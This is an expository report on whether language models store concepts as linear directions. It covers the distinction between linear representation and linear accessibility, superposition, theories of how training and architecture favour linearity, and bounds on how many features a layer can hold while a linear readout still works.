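# Whether Interpretable Features Must Be Linear: The Capacity of Earlier and Later Layers

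## What does it mean for a model to hold a concept as a direction?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To do this, it computes a long series of lists of numbers. Training, not a programmer, determines what those numbers represent, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work it out afterwards. Much of the field assumes that a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and that more of the concept means a longer step in that direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the phrase. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found five papers that had used it by the end of 2022, and 612 by December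 2025.

### Inside the model

Suppose a model has read a page about the weather and reaches the words "The temperature that day was". Writers finish the sentence with "cold", "mild" or "hot", depending on how warm the day was. The page never gives the temperature, but it mentions how fast the ice cream melted and how many layers people wore. Tom Angsten made up this example for a forum post on the limits of interpretable features. It is useful here because warmth comes in degrees.

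A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a list of d numbers for every token. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector, a point in d-dimensional space. It starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. Attention layers carry information between tokens. For example, one might carry what the model computed at "melted" forward to "was". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. They take many weighted sums of its vector, apply a simple non-linear function to each, and add a weighted mix of the results to the stream. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating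 them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Several research tools work directly on these vectors. A linear probe is a classifier or regressor that researchers train on labelled examples; here it would estimate the day's warmth from a weighted sum of the entries in the vector at "was". Steering means adding a vector, such as one that stands for warmth, to the activations in the middle of a run and checking whether "hot" becomes more likely. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns a large set of directions without labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the goal as rebuilding each activation vector by scaling and adding just a few of these directions. Ideally, one of the learned units, or latents, tracks warmth.

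### Storing a value and reading it back

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims that researchers have often treated as one. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not a model computes it. For example, a text's warmth and whether it is in French are both features.

*Linear representation* concerns how a layer's vector is put together. Each of the m features has a fixed vector aᵢ, and the activation vector for a text x is

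f(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + zₘ(x)·aₘ,

where zᵢ(x) is the value of feature i in that text. *Linear accessibility* concerns getting a value back out. Feature i is linearly accessible if there is a fixed vector bᵢ such that the weighted sum ⟨bᵢ, f(x)⟩ (multiply entry by entry, then add up) lies within a small error ε of zᵢ(x), for every text in some stated set.

Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if a layer stores a feature linearly, the next layer can read it linearly, because each neuron there starts by taking a weighted sum and so can select the feature in a single step. This works when the layer stores few features, but it can fail when many are crowded together. A layer of only two neurons is enough to show why.

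Suppose warmth has the vector (1, 0) and French has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A French page about a half-warm day then gives 0.5·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, 0.8). Measuring warmth by taking the dot product with the warmth vector returns 1.1 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.6 is interference from French. A better probe vector is (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of zero with the French vector and returns exactly 0.5 for this page.

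Now add a third feature, "this is HTML code", with the vector (0.6, −0.8). Only the zero vector has a dot product of zero with both the French and HTML vectors. So any weighted sum that measures warmth correctly when warmth is alone will be off by at least 0.6 on at least one of two pages, one purely French and one purely HTML. Warmth is still linearly represented in this layer, but it is not linearly accessible. If only one feature is active at a time, a non-linear procedure can still recover its value exactly, because the three vectors point in different directions and the procedure can check which line the activation lies on.

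Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. Garg and colleagues prove that, as the number of simultaneously active features grows, a linear readout needs a wider layer than a non-linear one does. A layer can therefore store features as a sum of scaled directions and still be too narrow for a linear readout to recover them. A concept can also be linearly accessible when the vector as a whole is not such a sum. For example, one neuron could carry warmth exactly while the rest of the layer represents some other concept along a curve.

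"The direction of a feature" can therefore mean either the vector one adds to increase warmth or the vector one uses to measure it. In the two-neuron layer, these are (1, 0) and (1, −0.75), respectively. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are almost perpendicular for every feature, though this requires long vectors. If both have length close to 1 and the error is small, they must nearly coincide. SAEs also have one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for rebuilding the activation. Researchers have wondered which set gives the "true" direction, but on this account a feature has one direction for detection and another for rebuilding.

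Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, found a different confusion in that paper's definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separated the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He cared much more about the second. He thought most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if addition and scaling failed. He was unsure whether the definition should also require that a linear function can read the feature, up to some noise.

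### Two questions about capacity

These definitions leave out how the vector was produced and what happens to it next. Angsten's post considers both. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page lists the post as *Limitations on the Interpretability of Learned Features from Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dated 30 July 2024.

Angsten starts from the data and only then turns to the model. Imagine a set of variables that describes exactly how the texts came to be as they are, and does so in the way that people find clearest. He calls these ideally interpretable features, and he does not insist that they exist. In his invented dataset the day's temperature is one of them, because that single number fixes how often writers pick each of the three words. Could a model, at a particular place inside it, hold such a feature as one linear feature? He breaks the question in two:

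- Do the earlier layers have enough capacity to encode the feature in that form?
- Do the later layers have enough capacity to give that one direction the same effect on the output as the real feature has?

This report calls the first upstream capacity and the second downstream capacity. The upstream layers, those before the layer in question, have to infer warmth from ice cream and coats and write the result as an amount of one fixed vector. They may fail just because there are too few of them.

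Suppose the layer represents warmth perfectly along a single direction. The true relation between warmth and the three probabilities can still have any shape. For example, as warmth increases steadily, the odds of one word against another might rise and then fall, and something after the layer has to produce that reversal. Angsten argues that a single direction is not enough to produce it when only the unembedding remains.

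A later point in a network has more computation before it and less after it, so the network might hold a concept as a direction only somewhere in the middle, or nowhere.

Even if the answer to either question is no, the model could still represent warmth by using several directions together, each of which makes little sense alone. Angsten assumed upstream capacity and examined only downstream capacity, in a model with one layer. He also assumed that the model's own features are directions in superposition, and he called his evidence weak.

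### All features, or some?

People mean different things by the linear representation hypothesis. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version much more speculative. He pointed out that finding many linear features is only weak evidence that the rest are linear too.

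Even the strong form applies only to the features the network uses, which need not be the ones a person would choose. If a model represents warmth with three directions that each cover part of the range, every one of its features may be a direction even though warmth itself is not. Understanding a model through its directions requires a further premise, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction stands for something a human can interpret in isolation. Smith doubts this premise, and *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the counting variable of a loop as one example. A network could well devote a direction to such a variable, but nobody would make sense of it by looking at inputs and outputs, because its meaning lies in the procedure it belongs to.

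Lee and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the weak claim is hard to refute. Whenever a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can answer that it was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues think researchers have already refuted the strong claim by finding, for instance, that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Most papers that invoke the hypothesis mean the weak version, and a large share of them invoke it only to justify a linear tool. Their evidence may come from a different feature in a different layer from the one they study.

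The survey recommends making the claim about a specific model, location in the model, feature and dataset, because changing any of these can change whether it holds. Nanda and colleagues, for example, probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the feature was redefined as whether a stone was "mine" or "yours", accuracy in a middle layer of the same model reached 99 percent. The dataset matters too. Researchers had reported 75 percent accuracy for GloVe, a set of word vectors, on analogies of the king-and-queen kind, which vector arithmetic can solve if the relations are linear. On a larger set of analogies, its accuracy dropped below 30 percent.

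In the survey's formal version, h(x) is the activation vector at the chosen location, y(x) is the correct value of the feature, and D is the distribution of texts. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

average over x from D of error(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

If the error is the fraction of wrong answers, this means a linear probe reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. Researchers have to choose ε beforehand, so linearity becomes a matter of degree with a stated cut-off.

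Lee and colleagues use "linearly represented" for roughly what Garg and colleagues call linearly *accessible*, and the term puts no condition on how the vector is built up. Garg and colleagues' test is stricter, because it requires a small error on every text in the set, while the test in Lee and colleagues' survey uses an average. A probe that is badly wrong on one text in a thousand can therefore pass the survey's test and fail the stricter one.

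### Formation and use

The survey also distinguishes claims about *formation* from claims about *use*, which correspond to the two capacity questions. A claim about formation concerns the path from the text to the vector, and whether the feature becomes linearly readable at a given layer. A claim about use concerns the path from the vector to the output, and whether the rest of the computation uses that representation. Papers on the hypothesis often conflate the two. A model might carry a readable value for warmth at "was" and still predict its next word from something else, such as how often "snow" appeared on the page.

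Linear probes test only formation, and even then their results must be interpreted carefully. A probe that is too powerful may learn the task from its own training labels and reveal little about the model. A linear probe can also fail even when the information is present. In work the survey reviews, White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones.

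Testing whether a model uses a representation requires an intervention. By the survey's definition, the model uses a representation if a specified change to the vector causes the corresponding change in the output. If we lower the warmth represented at "was", the probability of "cold" should rise as much as it would if the page described a colder day. A change in a probe's reading is not enough, because adding α times a vector v arithmetically shifts the reading along v by α‖v‖² in any model.

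Formation corresponds roughly to upstream capacity, and use to downstream capacity. The match is only rough because Angsten asked what a network *could* do, whereas the survey's tests concern what one trained network *does*. A successful probe shows that the earlier layers can form the direction, at least for that model and layer and on the texts it covers. A failed probe leaves the question open, because the earlier layers may be unable to compute warmth in time, or training may never have led them to do so. Steering has the same asymmetry. If adding a warmth vector doesn't change the three probabilities, the later layers may be unable to use it, or they may be getting warmth from somewhere else. Ruling out a direction altogether requires an argument about the architecture.

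## Does the way networks are built or trained force concepts to be linear?

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of weighted sums. Some researchers infer from this that a transformer must represent concepts as directions. Others claim only that training encourages it to. If concepts had to be directions, the failure of a well-trained linear probe at a layer would be good evidence that the model didn't represent the concept there.

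### What a single neuron can read

Elhage and colleagues make the best-known argument, which is that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly stored feature in a single step. If the activation vector stores a feature such as warmth non-linearly, a single neuron generally can't recover it, and the network has to use a layer to decode it first.

They also argued that simple computations tend to produce graded directions anyway, because a neuron that matches a template fires more strongly the better the match. Another reason they gave is that separate directions may help a network generalize, so that what it learns about warmth from English pages can carry over to French ones. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds layer normalization, which rescales the activation vector before a layer reads it. Rescaling removes the vector's overall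 length, so only information encoded in its direction survives. But Braun also lists normalization as a possible pressure against linearity, because combined with superposition it may push features to share directions or to spread over curved surfaces as the number of concepts grows.

How much a network gains from one-step reading depends on how accurate the reading is. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes two standards for saying that a layer represents a feature linearly. The usual standard requires a flat boundary that divides the activation vectors of texts that have the feature from those of texts that lack it. The stricter standard is essentially linear accessibility, which requires the reading to have only a small error on every input. Features compose, meaning that later layers can build new features out of them, if they meet the stricter standard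 but not if they are merely separable.

Suppose a neuron should fire only on pages that are both French and HTML. It adds a reading for each feature and fires if the total exceeds 1.5. This works if each reading is within 0.1 of 0 when the feature is absent and within 0.1 of 1 when it is present, because both features together give at least 1.8 and one alone gives at most 1.2. But if the readings are only guaranteed to be positive for yes and negative for no, a very French page that isn't HTML might have a French reading of 5 and set off the neuron. High linear probe accuracy shows that a feature is linearly separable, but the one-step argument also requires its readings to stay close to fixed values.

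A later layer can also use a feature without reconstructing it accurately, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. For example, to decide whether "snow" is a plausible next word, a model only needs to detect whether the day was below freezing. Elhage and colleagues concluded only that non-linear representations are generally inefficient, not that networks can't use them.

### What passes through a linear map

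Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linearity is necessary. They start from two places where a transformer applies a purely linear map: the unembedding and one step within attention. Once an attention head has set how much weight each token gets, it multiplies the tokens' vectors by a fixed matrix (the value-output map) and adds up the weighted results.

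Their theorem covers what they call communicable features. A feature f is communicable if different contexts share the same value of it, and if there is a fixed vector φ such that

φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where W is the linear map, h(c) is the activation vector and g is some function. The theorem states that the part of h(c) that carries f then lies in a subspace that is the same for all contexts.

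To prove this, let w = Wᵀφ. The left-hand side becomes w·h(c), the dot product of the activation vector with one fixed vector. Two contexts with the same value of the feature must have the same dot product with w, so their activation vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, which don't affect the reading. This readout can therefore detect the feature only along w, which depends on the feature and the model's weights but not on the text.

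However, the definition of "communicable" already requires that a fixed weighted sum can read the feature, which is close to the definition of linear accessibility. If a model holds warmth in a form that no weighted sum can read, warmth isn't communicable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem therefore shows only that if a later part of the model reads a concept with a weighted sum, it does so along a fixed direction. It doesn't show that the model must read the concept that way.

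Even the conditional is weaker than it looks, because g can be any function and the subspace can have several dimensions. Since g can be any function, the reading need not rise with the feature. For temperature, it could be 1 on mild days and 0 on both cold and hot ones. Saurez and colleagues bound the number of dimensions at K − 1 for a feature with K linearly separable values. A yes-or-no feature then gets a single direction, but the day of the week could take up six dimensions, and a circle needs only two.

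A linear map will also usually turn a set of activation vectors that lies on a curve into another curve. An attention head could therefore copy a non-linear code for warmth from "melted" to "was", and an MLP layer could decode it there. The list of linear interfaces does not include MLP layers or the computation of attention weights, which compares tokens by multiplying functions of their vectors together. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used in that comparison may not follow their theorem.

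They also tested what happens without a linear readout. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, and replaced the unembedding with an MLP. (Modulo 7, for instance, 3 ÷ 5 = 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.) They also trained a separate linear probe on the same hidden vectors, without letting the probe's training alter the network. On held-out problems, the MLP reached about 95 percent accuracy, while the linear probe reached only about 20 percent.

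With some random starting weights, the network learned a Fourier solution, in which it arranges the numbers around circles and does arithmetic by rotation. The linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs. A linear probe can read answers from a circle because it computes a separate weighted sum of a point's coordinates for each answer, and the sum is highest for the answer at the matching angle.

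Saurez and colleagues take the result as support for their theorem. A linear head that reached 95 percent accuracy would itself be a linear probe with that accuracy, so the hidden vectors would be linearly readable by definition. The MLP result is more informative because it shows that a network with a non-linear readout can solve the task without making the answer linearly readable, although 20 percent is still well above the 1 percent expected from guessing. Middle layers of ordinary transformers also have a non-linear readout, which consists of all the layers that follow.

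They also tested whether the vector for a class word gives the direction of the class. For example, they took the vector for "mammal", subtracted the average over all the class words, and used the result to classify animals. In LLaMA3-8B, an open language model from Meta, the best attention head sorted animals into six groups with 84 percent accuracy. In the much smaller GPT-2, the best head identified which of six emotions a text expressed 17 percent of the time, which is about chance, while the model's own output was right half the time. Perhaps GPT-2 uses emotion directions that differ from those of the emotion words. But it has the same kinds of linear maps as LLaMA3-8B, so those maps don't by themselves make a class word's vector point in the direction of its class.

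### What training favours

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trace linearity to the training objective. They treat concepts as yes-or-no variables. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to a royal but leaves gender open, and the next token, "king" or "queen", determines the gender. Each context x has a vector f(x), each token y has a vector g(y), and the model's next-token probabilities are the softmax of the dot products f(x)·g(y).

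Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits:

ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose the model has learned the same odds of male against female in every context that leaves gender open, whether the sentence is about royalty or ordinary people. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with every such context's vector. The two differences are therefore equal within the space that those vectors span, so gender has a single direction there. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues call it stringent. Real text often violates it because the odds of "he" against "she" differ between sentences about nurses and miners.

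Their second result concerns contexts that determine gender, and it doesn't need matching odds. If the text has made clear that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so gradient descent can always lower the loss by pushing the logits further apart. The vectors keep growing, but earlier work on this kind of problem had shown that their direction converges to the one that separates the two cases by the widest margin. The separation problem is the same for king–queen and man–woman, so the difference vectors for both pairs converge to the same direction. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified loss with two contexts, one for each value of the concept, and with the context vectors held fixed. In a further theorem, the context vectors are trained too, from a suitable starting point, and line up with the token differences.

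In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for any one concept had an average cosine similarity between 0.97 and nearly 1, where 1 means exactly parallel. The similarities were lower in a real model, LLaMA-2-7B, but the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences still aligned better with related token pairs than with unrelated ones.

The theory covers only the last layer because it takes the dot product of f(x) directly with the token vectors. In a transformer, only the vector just before the unembedding is used this way. The theory doesn't model earlier layers, and treats f as a lookup table that can assign any vector to any context. Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs therefore can't justify claims about intermediate layers, even though experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure there.

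Jiang and colleagues also concluded that linear structure is not specific to the choice of architecture. This is right about whatever computes f(x), but their formula assumes a linear unembedding. If an MLP replaces it, the log-odds are no longer a dot product, and the first proof fails at its first step. The modular division experiment made this replacement, so its result does not contradict the theorems, but it does show how much the theory depends on the linear unembedding.

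Both theorems about gradient descent describe training that goes on forever. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out the whole course of training for a simpler network and found that it can end well short of a perfect direction. Their data has two concepts, shape and colour. They take the difference between squares and circles among red items, take the same difference among blue items, and measure the cosine similarity α between the two. If α = 1, a single shape direction serves both colours. For a two-layer network without non-linearities, α ends at

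α = (1 − √(ν_in·ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in·ν_out)).

Here ν_in is the strength of the shape–colour interaction in the inputs relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν_out is the same ratio for the outputs the network has to learn. If the network has to output shape and colour separately, ν_out is zero and α is 1, the perfect alignment that earlier theories had predicted for this case. If the task includes a small interaction, with ν_in = 1 and ν_out = 0.04, α falls to 0.67.

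Greater depth raises alignment in these linear networks, while non-linearities lower it. Yang and colleagues proved that the outputs of two common non-linear functions are less aligned than their inputs, and they found the same pattern in Gemma 4, an open language model. Their proofs don't cover next-token prediction, but they make it plausible that concepts become linear to different degrees, depending on the data as well as the architecture.

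### Common facts and rare ones

There is direct evidence from language models that the data matters. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should complete with "trumpet". Many non-linear steps lie between the vector for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and the final vector that yields "trumpet". For some relations, though, a single matrix W and offset b approximate the whole computation for nearly every subject:

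final vector ≈ W·(subject vector) + b.

Merullo and colleagues estimated W by averaging, over eight examples, how the final vector responds to small changes in the subject vector. They then used the fitted map to edit the subject vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that worked.

This score correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together in the training data. It correlated less with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Average scores passed 0.9 once the pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference. Relations that were frequent enough already had good linear maps after 41 billion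 of OLMo's roughly 2 trillion training tokens. Scores were high for the relation between a country and its largest city, but low for those between a company and its CEO and between a star and its constellation.

The same network handles all these relations with the same layers, so the architecture can't be forcing every relation into linear form. Gaps in a model's knowledge don't fully explain why linear maps fail for some relations. According to Lee and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that models learned company–CEO facts well even though a linear map captured them poorly.

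"Linear" here describes a map from one layer to another across a whole relation, so a poor score doesn't show that a linear probe would fail to read any particular fact. Because W comes from responses to small changes, a better matrix might also exist. Some relations below the thresholds also had good maps. The link with frequency is a correlation. To show that co-occurrence causes linearity, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on data that mentions, say, companies alongside their CEOs more or less often.

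### The price of a non-linear code

An MLP layer can read features that no single weighted sum can. Take the earlier two-neuron layer, with warmth at (1, 0), French at (0.6, 0.8) and HTML at (0.6, −0.8), and call the two activations x and y. If only one feature is active at a time, three neurons of the common ReLU type, which replaces negative sums with zero, can read warmth without interference:

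warmth = ReLU(x) − 0.75·ReLU(y) − 0.75·ReLU(−y).

A purely French page gives 0.6 − 0.6 − 0 = 0, a purely HTML page gives 0.6 − 0 − 0.6 = 0, and a warm page gives its warmth value. This takes three neurons and one layer of depth before anything else can use the result.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the price of a more exotic code, which packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. Let x now be warmth and y the formality of the writing. The code cuts warmth into Z bands and records formality as the position within the band:

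t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where ⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down. With Z = 3, a warmth of 0.5 and a formality of 0.4 give t = 1.4/3, or about 0.47. Recovering formality takes a sawtooth function, which climbs from 0 to 1 three times as t increases. ReLU neurons can't make the sudden drops but can approximate them with steep slopes. Even a rough version with three bands lost less information, measured by squared error on random values, than storing the average of the two numbers or just one of them. Elhage and colleagues estimated a cost of 12 neurons per band, or 36 in total for packing and unpacking.

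They doubted that real networks use such codes widely. A model has to unpack the numbers before it can do much with them, so the code is only useful if it saves space over many layers. Gradient descent may also struggle to find the steep slopes the code needs and to make the packing and unpacking match. Superposition is an efficient way to save space when few features are active at once, and they suspected that it works better than these codes in large models, though they called this an intuition.

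Attention creates another problem for the code. Suppose a head averages two tokens that both have a formality of 0.4, but one has a warmth of 0.5 and the other 0.9. Their codes are about 0.47 and 0.80, and the average, 0.63, decodes to a formality of 0.9. If the model had stored formality as a direction, the average formality would still be 0.4.

A nonlinear code is easier to unpack when more layers follow it. A code at layer 10 of a 40-layer model has thirty MLP layers after it that could do the unpacking. After the last layer, only the unembedding and the softmax remain, so there are no neurons left to unpack a code.

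## How many concepts can one layer hold so that a linear readout still works?

Superposition lets a layer with d dimensions hold more than d features, but the features then interfere with one another. How many fit before linear readouts fail depends mostly on how many are active at once and how reliable the readouts must be.

### Two features in one number

In the smallest case, a single neuron holds two features. Let f₁ be 1 on French pages and 0 on all others, and let f₂ be 1 on HTML pages and 0 on all others. Each is 1 with probability p, independently of the other, and the neuron's activation is h = f₁ − f₂. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares a non-linear and a linear way to recover f₁ and f₂ from h.

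A ReLU readout takes ReLU(h) as the value for French and ReLU(−h) as the value for HTML. Both are right on a page that has neither feature or just one. On a page with both, h is 0, so both features appear to be absent. This happens with probability p². The variance of a yes-or-no feature is p(1 − p), so the readout explains this share of it:

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

R² is 89 percent if each feature is present on one page in ten, and 99 percent if each is present on one page in a hundred. It approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer.

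The best linear readout for French is p + h/2. When p is small, this gives about 0.5 on a French page, where the right value is 1, and about −0.5 on an HTML page, where the right value is 0. A larger weight on h would reduce the error on French pages but increase it on HTML pages. The readout explains exactly half the variance at any p, because its errors become rarer at the same rate as the feature.

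A linear *classifier* does much better, because the rule "French if h is above 0.5" is wrong only on pages with both features, which is one page in 10,000 when p is 0.01. French is almost perfectly linearly separable here, though it is far from linearly accessible.

Sharing the neuron reduces error if the features are rare. A neuron that represented only French would miss every HTML page, giving an average squared error of p. The shared neuron has an average squared error of 2p² over the two features, which is smaller when p is below one half.

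Elhage and colleagues trained small toy networks to see whether they would learn such arrangements. Each network multiplies a list x of m feature values by a matrix A to compress it into d numbers, then reconstructs the list as ReLU(AᵀAx + b). The columns of A are the feature directions, and b is a list of offsets. Each feature value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. In training, errors on more important features count for more.

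With five features in two dimensions and no zero values, the model represented the two most important features in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When values were zero 80 percent of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, like French and HTML above. At 90 percent, it represented all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the term "partial representation" for the middle case, in which directions overlap but some features are still missing.

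Without the ReLU, the models never stored more features than they had dimensions, because the added interference always increased the error at least as much as storing the extra feature reduced it. The ReLU changes this by setting negative readings to zero, so negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active. A negative offset can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the readings of active features too.

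### Interference and the room for directions

Let aᵢ be the direction of feature i, zᵢ its value and bᵢ the vector of its linear probe. The probe's reading is

zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over all other features j.

The sum is the interference. Each active feature adds its value times the overlap between its direction and the probe.

Suppose for now that every direction has length 1 and also serves as its own probe. A bound that Welch published in 1974 limits how small the overlaps can be. For m directions in d dimensions, with m greater than d, at least one pair must satisfy

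|⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

When m is much larger than d, this is close to 1/√d. At d = 4,096, some pair must overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016.

The bound follows from the m × m matrix of overlaps between the directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are non-zero because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of the squared overlaps equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, giving m²/d. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of m leaves at least m(m − d)/d for the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries. The largest squared overlap between two different directions is at least the average, so it is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

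Many directions fit just above this floor. If each entry of each direction is randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2), so d dimensions can hold at least e^(dμ²/4) directions with no overlap above μ. At a width of 4,096 and μ = 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions. Doubling the width raises this to about 780 million, and doubling μ instead raises it to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

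Interference adds up, so a readout can be inaccurate even when every pair of features overlaps only slightly. Ten active features that each overlap a probe by 0.1 can shift its reading by 1. Some combinations can even destroy the information. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a ReLU readout recovers any one of them exactly when it is active alone. But when all three are equally active, they cancel to the zero vector, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

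### The cost of decoding linearly

Garg and colleagues therefore calculate the width needed for all inputs with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. As before, ε is the largest error allowed.

For non-linear decoding, the answer comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. A width of order k log(m/k) is enough, and as Elhage and colleagues note, no smaller order will do. One decoder that works at this width is basis pursuit, which finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation vector. It recovers every allowed input exactly if the feature directions are suitable, and random ones usually are. The formula is close to the number of bits needed to specify which k of m features are active, which is about k log₂(m/k).

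For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove two bounds:

- a width of order k² log m is enough;
- a width of at least order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary, provided that ε is greater than √5·k^(3/2)/√m.

With either basis pursuit or a linear readout, the number of features m can grow exponentially with the width as long as k, the number active at once, stays fixed. Doubling k roughly doubles the width needed for basis pursuit but nearly quadruples it for a linear readout. Elhage and colleagues point out that the growth is no longer exponential if each feature is active with a fixed probability, because k then grows in proportion to m, and m can grow only in proportion to the width.

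The proof that k² log m is enough uses the random directions above, with each direction as its own probe. If no pair overlaps by more than ε/k, then k active features can shift a reading by at most k·(ε/k) = ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the formula for random directions gives this width.

The proof of the lower bound must hold for every choice of probes. It uses a table whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, the response of probe i to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d.

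1. A theorem of Alon's from 2003 shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than ε/k.
2. Draw a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between the members of each such pair. By Turán's theorem, a graph in which every group of that size contains a line must have many lines in total. Here there are enough that some probe responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
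3. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features fully active shifts the probe's reading by more than ε, although the probe's own feature is absent. This breaks the requirement, so d can't be that small.

The rank in Alon's theorem grows roughly as one over the square of the allowed entries. With entries of ε/k, that gives k²/ε².

Garg and colleagues prove that adding a ReLU to the readout doesn't avoid the k² here. The necessary width has the same order even if every feature is yes-or-no and a readout only has to land on the right side of a threshold. An offset followed by any increasing function, such as a ReLU, can't change which of two inputs gives the higher reading, so it can't help where a threshold fails. This is consistent with the French–HTML neuron, whose ReLU readout works on every input with k = 1 but fails on a page with both features.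 Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer decoder would help.

### Which vectors have to be perpendicular

The interference term multiplies each probe by the directions of other features, so each feature's direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes. The angle between two feature directions doesn't matter, although people often say that unrelated features must have nearly perpendicular directions. The angle between two probes doesn't matter either.

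Garg and colleagues show how far apart these conditions can be. Start with nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, called c₁ to cₘ, plus two more, a* and b*, that are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Now let

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*.

Any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, because the shared part 3a* makes up most of each one. The probes are almost perpendicular to a*, so the shared part barely affects their outputs. Each probe's output is still about 1 for its own feature and about 0 for every other feature.

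Two feature directions, such as the decoder weights of two SAE features, can therefore have a high cosine similarity without the features interfering. High similarity is much better evidence of interference if all the directions and probes have lengths close to 1, which rules out constructions like this one.

### A million features

Take m = 1,000,000 features, of which at most k = 10 are active at once, and require an error of at most 0.1. Garg and colleagues' construction needs overlaps below 0.1/10 = 0.01, and the width at which random directions can provide them is

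d = (2/0.01²) × 2 ln(1,000,000) = 20,000 × 27.63 ≈ 553,000.

That is more than half of the million dimensions needed to give every feature its own. A better arrangement might need fewer, but the Welch bound implies that keeping overlaps below 0.01 requires at least about 9,900 dimensions for any choice of directions. For comparison, k ln(m/k) is only about 115 here, although the compressed-sensing theorem multiplies that by a constant.

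Suppose that the layer has 4,096 dimensions, the directions are random, and the ten active features are chosen at random. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Overlaps are positive and negative equally often, so ten of them partly cancel, and their sum is typically √10/64, or about 0.05. This agrees with *The Ball and the Box* (2026), which puts the interference on a probe of length 1 at order √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions.

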